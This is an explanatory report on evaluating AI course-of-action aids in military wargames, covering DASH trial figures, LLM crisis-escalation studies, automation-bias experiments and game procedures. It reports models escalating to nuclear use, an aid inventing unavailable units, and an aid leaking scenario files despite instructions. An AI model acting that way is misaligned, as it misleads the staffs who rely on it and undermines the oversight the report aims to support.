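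Scorers sometimes miss faults, and the testers can measure how often by putting one fault in each of ten sound plans and mixing these in with the aid's plans. Suppose the scorers catch eight of the ten. If they also rejected 6 of the aid's 40 plans, the true number of bad plans is probably nearer 6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5, and the aid's viability rate is about 81%, not 85%.

The human plans are a standard of comparison only if the planners had a fair chance. They should be officers who normally do this work, with the same briefing as the aid and as much time as they would have in the game. The testers should also include every refusal, blank reply and unfinished plan in the aid's results, as Jensen and colleagues did in their experiment, because a staff that receives no plan has still lost the time it spent waiting.

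### How much 40 plans can show

Suppose the experts judge 34 of the aid's 40 plans viable, which is 85%. Another 40 problems would give a somewhat different figure, so the sponsor needs a range as well as a percentage. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives one:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of plans, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.85 and *n* = 40, the result is 0.819 ± 0.110, or about 71% to 93%. A test of 40 plans is therefore too small to show whether the aid is wrong nearly three times in ten or fewer than one time in ten.

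A list of plans is also more likely to include a bad option than the rate for single plans suggests. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten options on a list are viable is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so about 80% of such lists contain at least one bad option. That share is 97% if the viability rate is at the bottom of the interval and 52% if it is at the top.

However, errors are often not independent. If the aid uses the wrong runway length, every airlift on its list will fail. Fewer lists then contain a bad option, but those that do may contain five or six, so a staff that finds one bad plan should suspect the others on the same list.

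Clustered errors weaken the test as well. Suppose the 40 plans cover four problems, with ten plans each, and plans for the same problem tend to pass or fail together, with a correlation of 0.3. The 40 plans then provide about as much information as 11 independent ones (40 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3)), and the interval widens to roughly 55% to 96%. Testing one plan for each of 40 different problems is much better. When that is impractical, the testers can follow Jensen and colleagues, who calculated a rate for each scenario and then averaged the rates.

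### The US Air Force trials

The best-known trials of AI planning tools are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The second, DASH-2, took place in Las Vegas in July 2025. Six companies and one Air Force software team had two weeks to build tools for one task, choosing the best available weapon to destroy an identified target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the tools produced ten options in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in 16 minutes.

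The size of this advantage depends on how it is calculated. Breaking Defense calculates a 400-fold gain per option, while comparing only the two waiting times gives a 120-fold gain. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, spoke of recommendations "sixteen-fold faster" in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. A sponsor should therefore ask for the raw times.

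None of these figures includes the time people need to check the options. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who described the results to reporters, said not all the options were completely viable and a person would have to confirm them. The errors were subtle, like the sensor unsuited to the weather, so an expert needs time to find them. If an officer spends two minutes on each of ten options, checking them takes 20 minutes, longer than the human staff took to write their three.

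The official account is more favourable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley says the software was about as accurate as people. The two accounts are compatible if the people also made many mistakes, but neither gives a human error rate. Henley also reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No staff can check that many, and at a 70% validity rate about 90 of every 300 would be invalid.

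In one company's case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so one fault caused at least two-thirds of that tool's bad recommendations. A test that finds such a fault can let developers remove most of the errors at once. Because these errors shared a cause, the calculation for ten independent options would have been a poor guide to that tool's lists.

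DASH-3 followed in September 2025 and required fuller courses of action, such as protecting a disabled ship or moving aircraft from a damaged base. Henley reports that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the options people produced. People typically took around 19 minutes.

Ohlund himself explained why the gap is misleading in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them an hour to solve unfamiliar problems. Most had trained for air operations, and one junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. The operators received about 20 pages of briefing papers, which some forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company behind the best tool had normalised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated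 the written passages into a form its software could use. The trial therefore compared a well-prepared tool with poorly prepared people. Ohlund also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

Weather played only a limited part in DASH-3. The simulation could not fully represent it, so people introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed the fault General Claude described in DASH-2.

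Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the number of plans scored, the definition of "viable", or whether the scorers knew which plans came from software. The precision of the 97% figure depends on the number of plans. The Wilson interval is 83% to 99% if the figure came from 29 plans out of 30, but 94% to 98% if it came from 291 out of 300.

Reporting only the best tool's score also tends to overstate its performance. If seven equally good tools, each with a true viability rate of 85%, are scored on 40 plans each, the top score will average about 92% by luck alone. A sponsor who picks the top-scoring tool should test it again on new problems before quoting its score.

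The 2026 trials have not filled these gaps. In May, an event called MASH combined three functions: recommending actions against a target, matching weapons or other capabilities to those actions, and building courses of action around them. Linking tools can compound their errors. If three tools each erred independently 10% of the time, and any error spoiled the plan, only 73% of plans would be sound.

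In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley describes operators at MASH who acted as expert evaluators while the developers sat directly behind them. This is a good way to improve software, but it isn't blind scoring. One captain said that a team that had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking could complete five or six with the tool a week later. Part of that gain may come from a week's practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis was still under way and that "initial trends" matched earlier results.

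Another DASH took place in July 2026. Henley reports in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* that the task was to automate recommendations for action against targets and generate courses of action quickly. According to Henley, the organisers measured how operators performed with and without the companies' tools and showed them the results as they worked. That comparison could be very informative, but Henley gives no accuracy or viability figures.

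Suppliers' claims need the same scrutiny. *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*, in Defense and Munitions, reports that one product at a DASH event identified and responded to hostile formations in under two seconds, with 99% success. Reacting to a formation is a different task from writing a viable plan, so this figure can't be compared with the 97%. Claims also change as people repeat them. Small Wars Journal's account of the staff college game credits the DASH trials with cutting adjudication from hours to minutes, but DASH-2 and DASH-3 tested tools that generated options.

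These events had Red and Blue sides, and DefenseScoop calls them wargames. The evaluators scored the speed, number and quality of plans, but not the reasons behind the players' decisions. A high DASH score would be a reason to let an aid suggest options to the island staff, but it would not show that an analytic game produces better findings with the aid than without it.

### Identical prompts and irrelevant details

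The aid may write different plans from the same prompt, and the experts may have scored only one of them, so the testers should repeat a sample of prompts, as they would in the change-and-rerun test of a stated reason. If the aid puts a different option first in one run out of ten, testers will miss this 59% of the time with five runs and 12% of the time with 20.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava and colleagues asked five models for written recommendations in a military crisis. Each model's answers differed in substance, not just wording. The answers varied less when the prompt asked about a specific incident, perhaps because there were fewer reasonable responses. A planning staff may also get more consistent answers by asking which route to use on day four than by asking how to supply the island.

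Other work from that year studied escalation. Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in games between invented countries, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their choices changed with the scenario. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the studies are now useful mainly for their methods.

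The largest recent test is the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, a joint project of CSIS and Scale AI. They gave eight models 151 scenarios on nuclear policy and varied the country and the wording, which made 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times by choosing from a fixed list. There were no correct answers. The main measure of escalation was how often a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use, which ranged from 8% of replies for one model to 23% for another.

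All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time on every prompt would score about the same, since 0.85⁵ is 44%. But at least four of that model's five answers would match on 84% of prompts, and the actual figure was 67%. This suggests that the models were consistent on some prompts and badly divided on others, and a staff would not see this from a single average.

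Part of the disagreement may come from the order of the options, which the researchers shuffled on every run. For a sponsor, though, an aid that changes its advice because the options are in a different order is no more dependable than one that changes it at random.

In the fifth step, the testers look for this fault by extending the renamed-frigate check from the change-and-rerun test to other details with no military meaning, such as the order of the options or the date format.

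A staff needs to choose carefully which details should make no difference. In the nuclear benchmark, seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when North Korea was making the decision. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may be strategically appropriate, and that their design can't show whether they are. A staff shouldn't count it as an error if the aid predicts different behaviour from different enemies. The staff should measure the difference and ask someone who knows those countries whether it is plausible.

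Testers should also check the effect of dramatic language. For three of the eight models, the nuclear-option rate rose when the researchers added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a nuclear strike as a possible response. Scenario writers often add such lines to make players feel pressure. If the island scenario includes a line saying that Red's government will fall unless the blockade holds, the testers should run it with and without that line before anyone relies on the aid's forecast of Red.

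### Mapping where the aid fails

The last step is to sort the failures. Suppose the aid's 34 viable plans and 6 failures fall into four kinds of problem:

| Kind of problem | Viable plans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loading and timetables | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |
| Routes in good weather | 11 of 12 | 65% to 99% |
| Routes in bad weather | 5 of 8 | 31% to 86% |
| Plans that depend on Red's response | 6 of 8 | 41% to 93% |

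The overall 85% describes none of these rows well. Bad weather looks like a weakness, but eight problems are too few to be sure, so the testers might write 30 more bad-weather problems. Until they have the results, an officer should check by hand any route the aid proposes in poor weather. The good record on timetables justifies lighter checks there. Breaking down the results this way gives users separate evidence about each function of the system, which they need for what Lee and See call specificity.

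Testing an aid on one set of problems shows only how it performs under similar conditions. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crises, some with a deadline and some without, in which three language models played the opposing leaders. Against the other models, Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended game but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of the open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. A sponsor who had tested only open-ended games would have chosen the wrong model for a crisis with a time limit.

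The samples are too small for the exact percentages to mean much. The two models played each other six times, and Claude Sonnet 4 won the three open-ended games and lost the three with deadlines. Even if deadlines made no difference, two players who won three games each would produce a split that clean about one time in ten. Payne's more general warning rests on all 21 games, in which no model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. An aid built on such a model might never suggest that Blue evacuate the island or that Red lift the blockade, and a test that scores only the plans on the list would not reveal the omission. The testers should include a few problems in which conceding or withdrawing is the sensible choice.

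Performance on one subject is also a poor guide to performance on another, even within nuclear policy. When Jensen and colleagues compared their eight models in pairs, 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly on escalation but none did on whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons, so two models that behave alike on one subject may behave quite differently on another.

The format of the input can affect an AI aid's performance as much as the subject does. On 28 November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, held an experiment called Frontlines of Rasputitsa, which tested language models as adjudicators, players' assistants, faction leaders and scenario writers. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases. When AI ran a whole game alone, it told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. When people and AI played together,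 the AI taught the rules well but was weaker at applying them accurately. In the third phase, the organisers supplied the rules in a structured format, and the AI followed them significantly better.

The Joint Warfare Centre published no figures, and players may have improved from one round to the next through practice alone. But the result fits DASH-3, where the best tool had carefully prepared data. The testers should give the aid its information in the form the staff will use. If the supplier wants to tidy the data first, the sponsor can test both versions to measure how much of the score depends on the tidying. The first phase also shows why scorers need a checklist, since they can miss moves that broke the rules when the account of a game is fluent.

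Magnuson (2026) reports that NATO has used AI on a small scale to help organise one of its major exercises, and that its leadership has asked organisers to expand its use.

An AI system's predictions of an enemy are harder to test than its ability to follow rules. In another game in November 2025, an off-the-shelf AI system played Russia in a fictional Arctic crisis against defence attachés from NATO countries. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) found that the system put coherent and realistic pressure on the players through economic coercion and deniable operations, but was weak at representing leaders' psychology, strategic culture and friction between institutions.

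War also produces events that no test set contains. Nagy warns that AI decision aids have failed "catastrophically" when given information outside the range they were built for, and concludes that training data must match the conditions in which people will use the system. But Nagy quotes Admiral Nimitz, who said that the US Naval War College's games had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. An aid trained on those games would have had no examples of such attacks to learn from. Giving it facts about Japanese military culture might have helped, but, as Nagy points out, trust in an aid that depended on those facts would have been justified only against Japan.

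Testers can at least find out how the aid behaves in unfamiliar situations. They might write a problem in which Red scuttles old ships in the harbour mouth, or a neutral country offers to carry the stores. Some aids will report that the situation is unfamiliar or request more information, and others will produce a confident plan that ignores the new fact. A sponsor should know which kind it has bought, and should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the underlying model, because the earlier result may not hold for the new version.

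## Running play so that reliance follows evidence

A test score measures how often the aid is right when experts check its plans without time pressure. In a game, its value also depends on the players. They may accept its mistakes, ignore its good advice, or spend so long reading it that they miss what Red is doing. People worry less about the third problem than the other two, but it was the clearest result when researchers gave players a COA aid and tracked where they looked.

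### An aid that drew players away from the map

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the simulation company CAE and Dstl. Each participant guarded an industrial site with a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed response unit and an emergency vehicle. Threats such as intruders and false alarms appeared on a map at set times. Participants could send any unit to investigate a threat, but to resolve it they had to send every unit it required.

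The aid consisted of three linked language models:

- The first wrote a plan for the whole scenario before play began, using the mission, the available units, a list of threats and US Army manuals.
- The second turned that plan into a suggested next step, within about ten seconds, when the log of events changed.
- The third answered questions that participants typed.

Participants saw the suggested steps and the answers but never the overall plan, so they could judge whether to send the security guard now but not whether the whole plan made sense. The experiment therefore tested step-by-step advice under time pressure, whereas a staff compares complete courses of action.

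Ten CAE employees, none with military experience, took part. Each played four times, with and without the aid, at low demand (five threats, one after another) and at high demand (fourteen threats, some at the same time). The researchers varied the order of play to account for learning.

| Average result | Low demand, no aid | Low demand, aid | High demand, no aid | High demand, aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
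| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Seconds spent looking at the simulation | 363 | 269 | 386 | 312 |
| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 39 | 51 | 66 | 71 |

At high demand, players with the aid investigated about nine of the fourteen threats, compared with nearly twelve without it. They resolved about six with or without it. Eye-tracking showed that players spent about a fifth of their time looking at the aid's text, and correspondingly less on the map and event messages, which may explain why they investigated fewer threats. They asked the aid only about one substantive question per run and gave about four yes-or-no replies to its prompts.

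Price and colleagues conclude that task performance was "comparable across conditions". That is true of threats resolved and response times, but investigations fell, and their own test found the fall statistically significant. They also refer to "reduced objective performance" with the aid. Response times don't reflect this fall, because a threat that nobody investigated has no investigation time. For a site commander, two or three more unexamined threats would be a real loss, even if the number resolved stayed the same.

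Players' average trust score on a questionnaire also fell, from 70 at low demand to 52.5 at high demand. Nobody can tell whether players were right to trust the aid less, because the researchers judged its suggestions by reading the logs and did not measure its accuracy. They found most suggestions credible, but some replies were plainly false. When a player asked about sending more armed units, the aid said they were available, although its instructions listed only one. It also placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there is water.

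Another fault, which matters more to wargamers, was that the first model had received the scenario files, so players could ask it what would happen next and sometimes get the answer. The developers told it not to reveal future events, but it sometimes did. In the island scenario, a similar aid might recommend sailing because the scenario file shows that Red's minefield is a bluff. An organiser should not give the aid access to such files, since an instruction to keep them secret is not enough.

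The result applies most directly to games with a running clock. The task was also simple enough that players may not have needed help, the text was dense, the aid did not know where the units were, and the models are now old. A planning staff can stop to read, so a better aid might take much less of its attention. But the study is unusually relevant because it measured what players did and because the people who built the aid reported the unfavourable result.

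### When explanations help

Suppliers often propose explanations as the remedy for misplaced reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) identifies two broad approaches in the research. One makes people consider the evidence themselves. An example is the "cognitive forcing" that Buçinca and colleagues tested in 2021, where users must commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. The other tries to use explanations to help people understand the system better, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did.

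Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance. Explanations have had more mixed results. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, cite Bansal and colleagues (2021) among several studies suggesting that explanations can reinforce existing beliefs and lead people to misjudge what a system can do. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations raised trust in correct and incorrect suggestions alike, while links to sources had a more balanced effect. It also reports work that treats checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easy to understand.

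These findings are compatible if an explanation helps mainly by making errors easier to spot. If the aid recommends the airlift with three fluent paragraphs about tempo and surprise, the staff has more to read but no quicker way to find a mistake. If it instead shows "six aircraft, 12 tonnes each, one landing a day, runway open on all six days", the weather officer can immediately point out that fog will close the runway on four of them.

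A flawed explanation doesn't always make people doubt an AI's decision. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reviews research in which most participants who saw a correct AI decision with a faulty explanation tried to reconcile the two. Misleading pictures often persuaded people more than mistaken text, and combining them could mislead people even more. When the picture and the text conflicted, people were more likely to question the decision. A facilitator might therefore show the AI's route map and written reasons side by side and ask players to look for a mismatch.

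In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online participants whether they would use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research first. Some participants saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and some saw only a certainty score. All could open the two documents behind the verdict. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source, whether or not the AI was right. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed weak.

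That result concerns what people found useful, not whether they accepted fewer wrong verdicts. After early trials in which people read the documents and largely ignored the AI, the researchers added a five-minute limit and changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether participants would use the verdict. A staff with enough time and the right documents may likewise find little use for a recommendation.

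Evidence helps less when people only notice that it is there. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues summarise, participants over-relied less on answers that listed sources, but they opened a source only 22–28% of the time. The researchers had vetted those sources. Players could place the same confidence in a COA aid's citation to a naval manual even if the citation were wrong, so at least one player should open the manual.

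The StarCraft II study by Sanchez Hernandez, Connolly and colleagues, in *AI techniques in Gaming for C2*, comes closer to wargaming. Working on a Dstl programme for command and control (C2), they built one AI assistant to estimate where hidden enemy units were and another to identify the enemy's strategy. They then compared three screens for the strategy assistant, with graphical explanations, textual explanations or none. The explanations drew on Shapley values but left out the technical terms.

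Sanchez reports in *Human augmentation by AI agents in C2* that ten company employees, all experienced computer gamers, watched video clips and rated the screens. They trusted the screen without explanations least. Its average reliability rating fell to 2.1 out of 5 in a clip where the assistant wavered between two strategies, while the graphical screen stayed above 3 throughout. Most users preferred the graphics because they were quick to read. The text was rated higher for usability in the two clips where the assistant was growing more confident.

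Higher ratings don't necessarily reflect better-placed trust, and there is reason to doubt that they did here. The simplified strategy assistant was right 53% of the time overall and only 22% of the time in the first two minutes of a game, even when it received true information about the enemy. When the developers instead gave it the other assistant's estimates, as a real player would have to, its performance collapsed and it predicted the same strategy in every game. The users watched clips and made no decisions, so the study cannot show whether any screen would have helped them reject a wrong prediction.

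The interviews are more useful to a game designer. Users did not want the AI to tell them exactly what to do, and they thought the screens would work better for reviewing a game than for making decisions during one. Expert players wanted to see every strategy the enemy might be using, however unlikely, because they expected deception. A designer might therefore give the officer playing Blue's intelligence chief the full list of Red's possible responses, even if the rest of the staff sees only the most likely ones.

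### Automation bias in military tasks

Automation bias is the tendency to adopt a machine's recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023), in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, note that workload and lack of expertise also limit how well people can check an AI system. Requiring an officer to approve the system's output therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked it properly.

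Horowitz and Kahn studied this bias in a national security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). About 9,000 adults in nine countries looked at pictures of aircraft for a few seconds and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

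People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Some of the advice was right, so these rates measure how readily people changed their answers more than how often they were misled.

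Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On the easier pictures, where participants could verify the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both percentages are of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. For trials where it was wrong, the paper's statistical model estimates rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

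Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is doubtful. If it were right, under-reliance would be by far the bigger problem. They describe the 45% figure as covering cases where the advice contradicted the person's first answer. For the cadets, they count 516 trials, which is almost exactly the number of easier rounds with any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 of conditions ≈ 524). The figure therefore seems to include many cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

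The evidence for a difference in over-reliance is stronger, but the cause is uncertain. Cadets did better in practice rounds, with 77% correct against the public's 52%, but the difference in over-reliance remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Military education may explain the gap, as the paper suggests, but the comparison cannot prove it, partly because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Spotting a wing shape also differs from judging a resupply plan, where the officer may have nothing to compare the advice with.

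### Counting what players accept and reject

A sponsor can measure reliance directly if experts have already judged which recommendations are right. Suppose two teams receive the same 50 recommendations, of which 40 are right. Assume for now that a team always makes a right choice after rejecting a wrong recommendation and a wrong choice after rejecting a right one.

| | Aid alone | Team A | Team B |
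|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 40 | 36 | 34 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Right choices | 40 (80%) | 39 (78%) | 42 (84%) |

Under these assumptions, a team beats the aid only if it rejects more wrong recommendations than right ones. Team B does this, rejecting eight wrong and six right. Team A rejects three wrong and four right, so it would have done better to accept everything. A sponsor who wants people to use the aid might still prefer Team A, because it accepts 86% of the recommendations and Team B accepts only 72%.

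Team A's position is common. *AI Knows Best?* reports that people working with AI often do better than people alone but no better than the AI alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes one cause: people follow recommendations even when their own judgement would have been better.

Real choices are less clear-cut than those in the table. Several plans may be viable, so rejecting a right recommendation doesn't always lead to a wrong choice. A team that spots a bad plan may also replace it with another bad one, and then spotting the error hasn't helped. If only half of Team B's replacements for the eight wrong recommendations are viable, and it still chooses wrongly after rejecting the six right ones, it scores 38 out of 50, or 76%, which is lower than the aid's score.

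A sponsor should also collect results from several sessions before judging a team or a procedure, because a small sample can show a wide gap by chance. Team A accepted seven of the ten wrong recommendations and Team B accepted two. If the two teams were equally careful and their decisions independent, a gap at least that wide would still arise about 7 times in 100.

Questionnaires are a poor substitute for these counts, and Cohen and colleagues warn that repeatedly asking people about trust can distort the results. The log should also record who proposed accepting each recommendation and who objected, since a captain may accept the decoy plan only because the colonel likes it.

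### A procedure for the island game

The staff can influence these counts through the order in which it sees things. Suppose the island staff has the aid's ten options available but agrees to the following sequence:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| The staff writes its own options | 40 |
| It reads the aid's ten options, unranked, and marks each as viable or not | 30 |
| Players put questions to the aid | 15 |
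| One officer argues against the leading option | 10 |
| The facilitator reveals the aid's ranking and test record, and the staff chooses | 10 |

The sequence takes 105 minutes, slightly less than the two hours the staff needs to play one option against one enemy course of action. A staff that must brief the commander in half an hour does not have time for it, but could keep a shortened first step in which each officer writes down a preferred option in five minutes.

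**Writing options first** is cognitive forcing applied to a team. It gives the staff an alternative if it rejects the aid's plan, and gives the analyst a record of what the players thought of unaided. If the log already lists "convoy, night runs, airlift", the decoy plan clearly came from the aid. The main drawback, besides the time it takes, is that people may defend what they have written. In the aircraft experiments, where participants had to answer first, cadets changed only 14% of their answers after receiving advice. The facilitator can reduce this attachment by having officers mark one another's plans. In a game designed to find out how staffs work with an aid from the start, writing options first would change the behaviour the sponsor wants to observe.

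Players who see "1. Convoy" at the top of a list may dismiss the other nine options. If the aid instead shows the options in random order and delays its ranking until the staff has marked them, players have to examine each one, at about three minutes per option. That sacrifices part of the speed for which the staff wanted the aid. The ranking is still useful afterwards, because the players and the analyst can investigate where it disagrees with the staff's marks. For example, if the aid puts the decoy plan first and the staff has marked it unviable, one of the two assessments has missed something.

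Confidence figures need more care than rankings because they may not mean what players think. In Parakh and Feigh's naval game, the score came from the probability that the aid's learned policy assigned to the recommended action. It showed how strongly the policy favoured that action, not how likely the action was to be right. Verbal descriptions can also mislead. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" as when told that testing was still under way. The researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the description gave the cadets no real information about it.

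A better figure for the island, such as "five of eight bad-weather routes viable", would come from the tests before the game. Someone has to match each option to the right kind of problem beforehand, and some options will have no match. A single overall percentage is easier to supply but may have little effect. When the StarCraft researchers told users that the assistant was 68% or 88% accurate, their trust did not change significantly.

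The facilitator can add a few recommendations with known faults to the list, such as an airlift planned without accounting for the fog. These provide the wrong recommendations required for the reliance table. If a staff misses 30% of such faults, it has an 83% chance of missing at least one of five independent faults, and a 97% chance of missing at least one of ten. Players should know beforehand that the list may contain planted faults, but not which recommendations have them.

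The timing of planted faults affects how players respond to them. Parakh and Feigh cite research in which people who first saw a correct AI suggestion relied on the AI more than people who first saw an incorrect one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An early fault may therefore keep players alert, but it may also make them reject good plans later, which would show up in the table.

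Planted faults are the riskiest of these measures. If the staff adopts a plan containing one, the rest of the game follows from the organisers' sabotage, and no finding should rest on it. Planted faults are safest in a rehearsal or a separate set of problems, and should never appear in the working list of a staff planning a real operation. Wherever the facilitator uses them, the debriefing should identify every one, explain the fault and ask how players missed or caught it. Otherwise an officer may leave believing that the runway is open in fog, or that the aid itself made the mistakes the organisers planted.

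**Assigning a challenger.** One officer has ten minutes to argue against the leading option, whoever proposed it. In the island example, the challenger might ask what happens to the decoy plan if Red ignores the empty cargo ship. Because dissent is the challenger's duty, a junior officer in the role should be less likely to defer to the colonel. This benefit is inferred from how groups behave, and the aircraft experiments don't bear on it because participants worked alone. Software could provide some of the same help. Warren and colleagues describe a proposal called evaluative AI, in which a system presents evidence for and against each option without recommending one.

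Assigning a challenger leaves one fewer person to develop the plan, and required objections can become a formality or lead the team to reject a good option. Rotating the role helps keep the objections from becoming a formality. The analyst can also record which rejections began with the challenger and check whether the rejected recommendations were wrong. If the challenger leads the team to reject more good plans than bad ones, the role has made the team worse.

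**Making time for questions.** The CAE players asked few questions even at low demand, which Price and colleagues suggest may be because the task was so simple. Extra time alone may therefore not prompt more questions, but a pause at least lets players ask them without looking away from the map during play. If play cannot pause, one person can operate the aid and pass on only what matters, but the team loses a player and the operator may filter out something important. Somebody should check factual answers against the scenario's list of forces before the staff uses them. Otherwise, the staff may build a plan around a second armed unit that does not exist. Pauses also remove time pressure, so in an experiment on decisions under pressure, every team should have the same pauses, including teams without an aid.

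Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little AI background were the most easily swayed by AI advice, and a one-hour tour of an aid's successes might produce more such people. Their study compared different people, however, so it doesn't show how training changes any one person. A sensible training session would give players some problems on which the aid succeeded in testing and others on which it failed, and tell them immediately whether they were right to accept its plan. This could take half a day and would need repeating when the supplier changes the model. Players may also learn to look only for the faults they practised on, so the game should include different ones.

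### Finding the right mistake in the debriefing

Players also learn about an aid from how the game turns out, and they can easily learn the wrong lesson. Parakh and Feigh tested this with a naval game in which each player commanded five aircraft and had to attack an enemy carrier while defending a friendly one. Two AI advisers, trained by reinforcement learning, recommended how many aircraft to send to attack and how many to defend. The player made a decision each minute for up to seven minutes and received a score at the end.

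The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players generally scored higher when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, whereas the defence adviser favoured sending them immediately and together. After a bad game, many players left their defence unchanged and delayed their attack, which had less effect on the score. They had apparently blamed the wrong decision and therefore the wrong adviser. Parakh and Feigh call this biased error attribution.

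The analysis covers only 26 players, and the researchers inferred blame from changes in play. They had collected the players' own explanations but not analysed them. The "best" defence was only the one that had scored highest in these games. They also pooled players who saw confidence scores with those who did not, so the study doesn't show whether the scores helped. Still, the difficulty arose because results came long after the decisions behind them, and that is true of most wargames.

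Suppose that in the island scenario, the convoy loses a ship on day six. The players blame the aid's weather forecast because the sea was rough that day, but the real cause may be the aid's advice on day four to send one frigate ahead, which left the cargo ships with a single escort. If the players leave the game distrusting the forecasts, they will reject good ones next time and continue to accept bad advice about escorts.

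The facilitator can guard against this by asking players to write down which decision they think caused the loss before discussion starts. The group then goes through the decisions in order, looking at what the aid recommended, what the staff did and what information each had at the time. Where players disagree about the cause, they can return to the suspected turn, change that one decision and play on. One replay takes up to two hours and does not prove that the decision caused the loss, because Red may respond differently or the dice may fall another way. A combat model that can rerun the turn many times with each choice gives a much stronger comparison, provided the staff has agreed how Red would behave in both cases.

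## Recording discarded options and reporting to the sponsor

A group that wants to replay a turn with a different choice has to know what the other choices were, but few logs help much with this. Ellison and Shepherd observe that most games rely on records of decisions and their consequences, plus feedback from players and facilitators. They suggest comparing each decision with every other decision the player could have made. An AI aid could make that comparison easier by storing the plans it discards. Unless someone sets it to do so, thousands of plans may be lost before a player sees any.

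### What the discarded options are worth

Recording why each option was rejected lets the sponsor see which assumption decided the choice. Suppose Blue chooses a decoy plan over an airlift, and the report mentions only the decoy plan. The sponsor can't tell whether Blue rejected the airlift because aircraft are a poor way to supply an island or because the forecast had fog on four of the six days. If fog was the reason, the same staff with the same aircraft might choose the airlift in a clearer month such as May.

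The note also lets the sponsor reopen the option when that assumption changes. Researchers at RAND wanted this ability decades ago. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a crisis game that had two requirements unusual for its type. It needed a system for recording play for later analysis and a design that let researchers change key variables and run the game again. If the note records that fog ruled out the airlift, an analyst knows to change the weather in the next run.

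*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) traces the case for recording reasons to Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a working group on wargame validity. He held that players' reasoning is more worth keeping than their decisions. Epstein also cites work by CNA, an American research organisation, on the "hand wave", in which events in a game break its rules because the umpires have lost track of their own assumptions. CNA's remedy is to write down the major assumptions behind each assessment. The same remedy works for the assumptions of players and aids.

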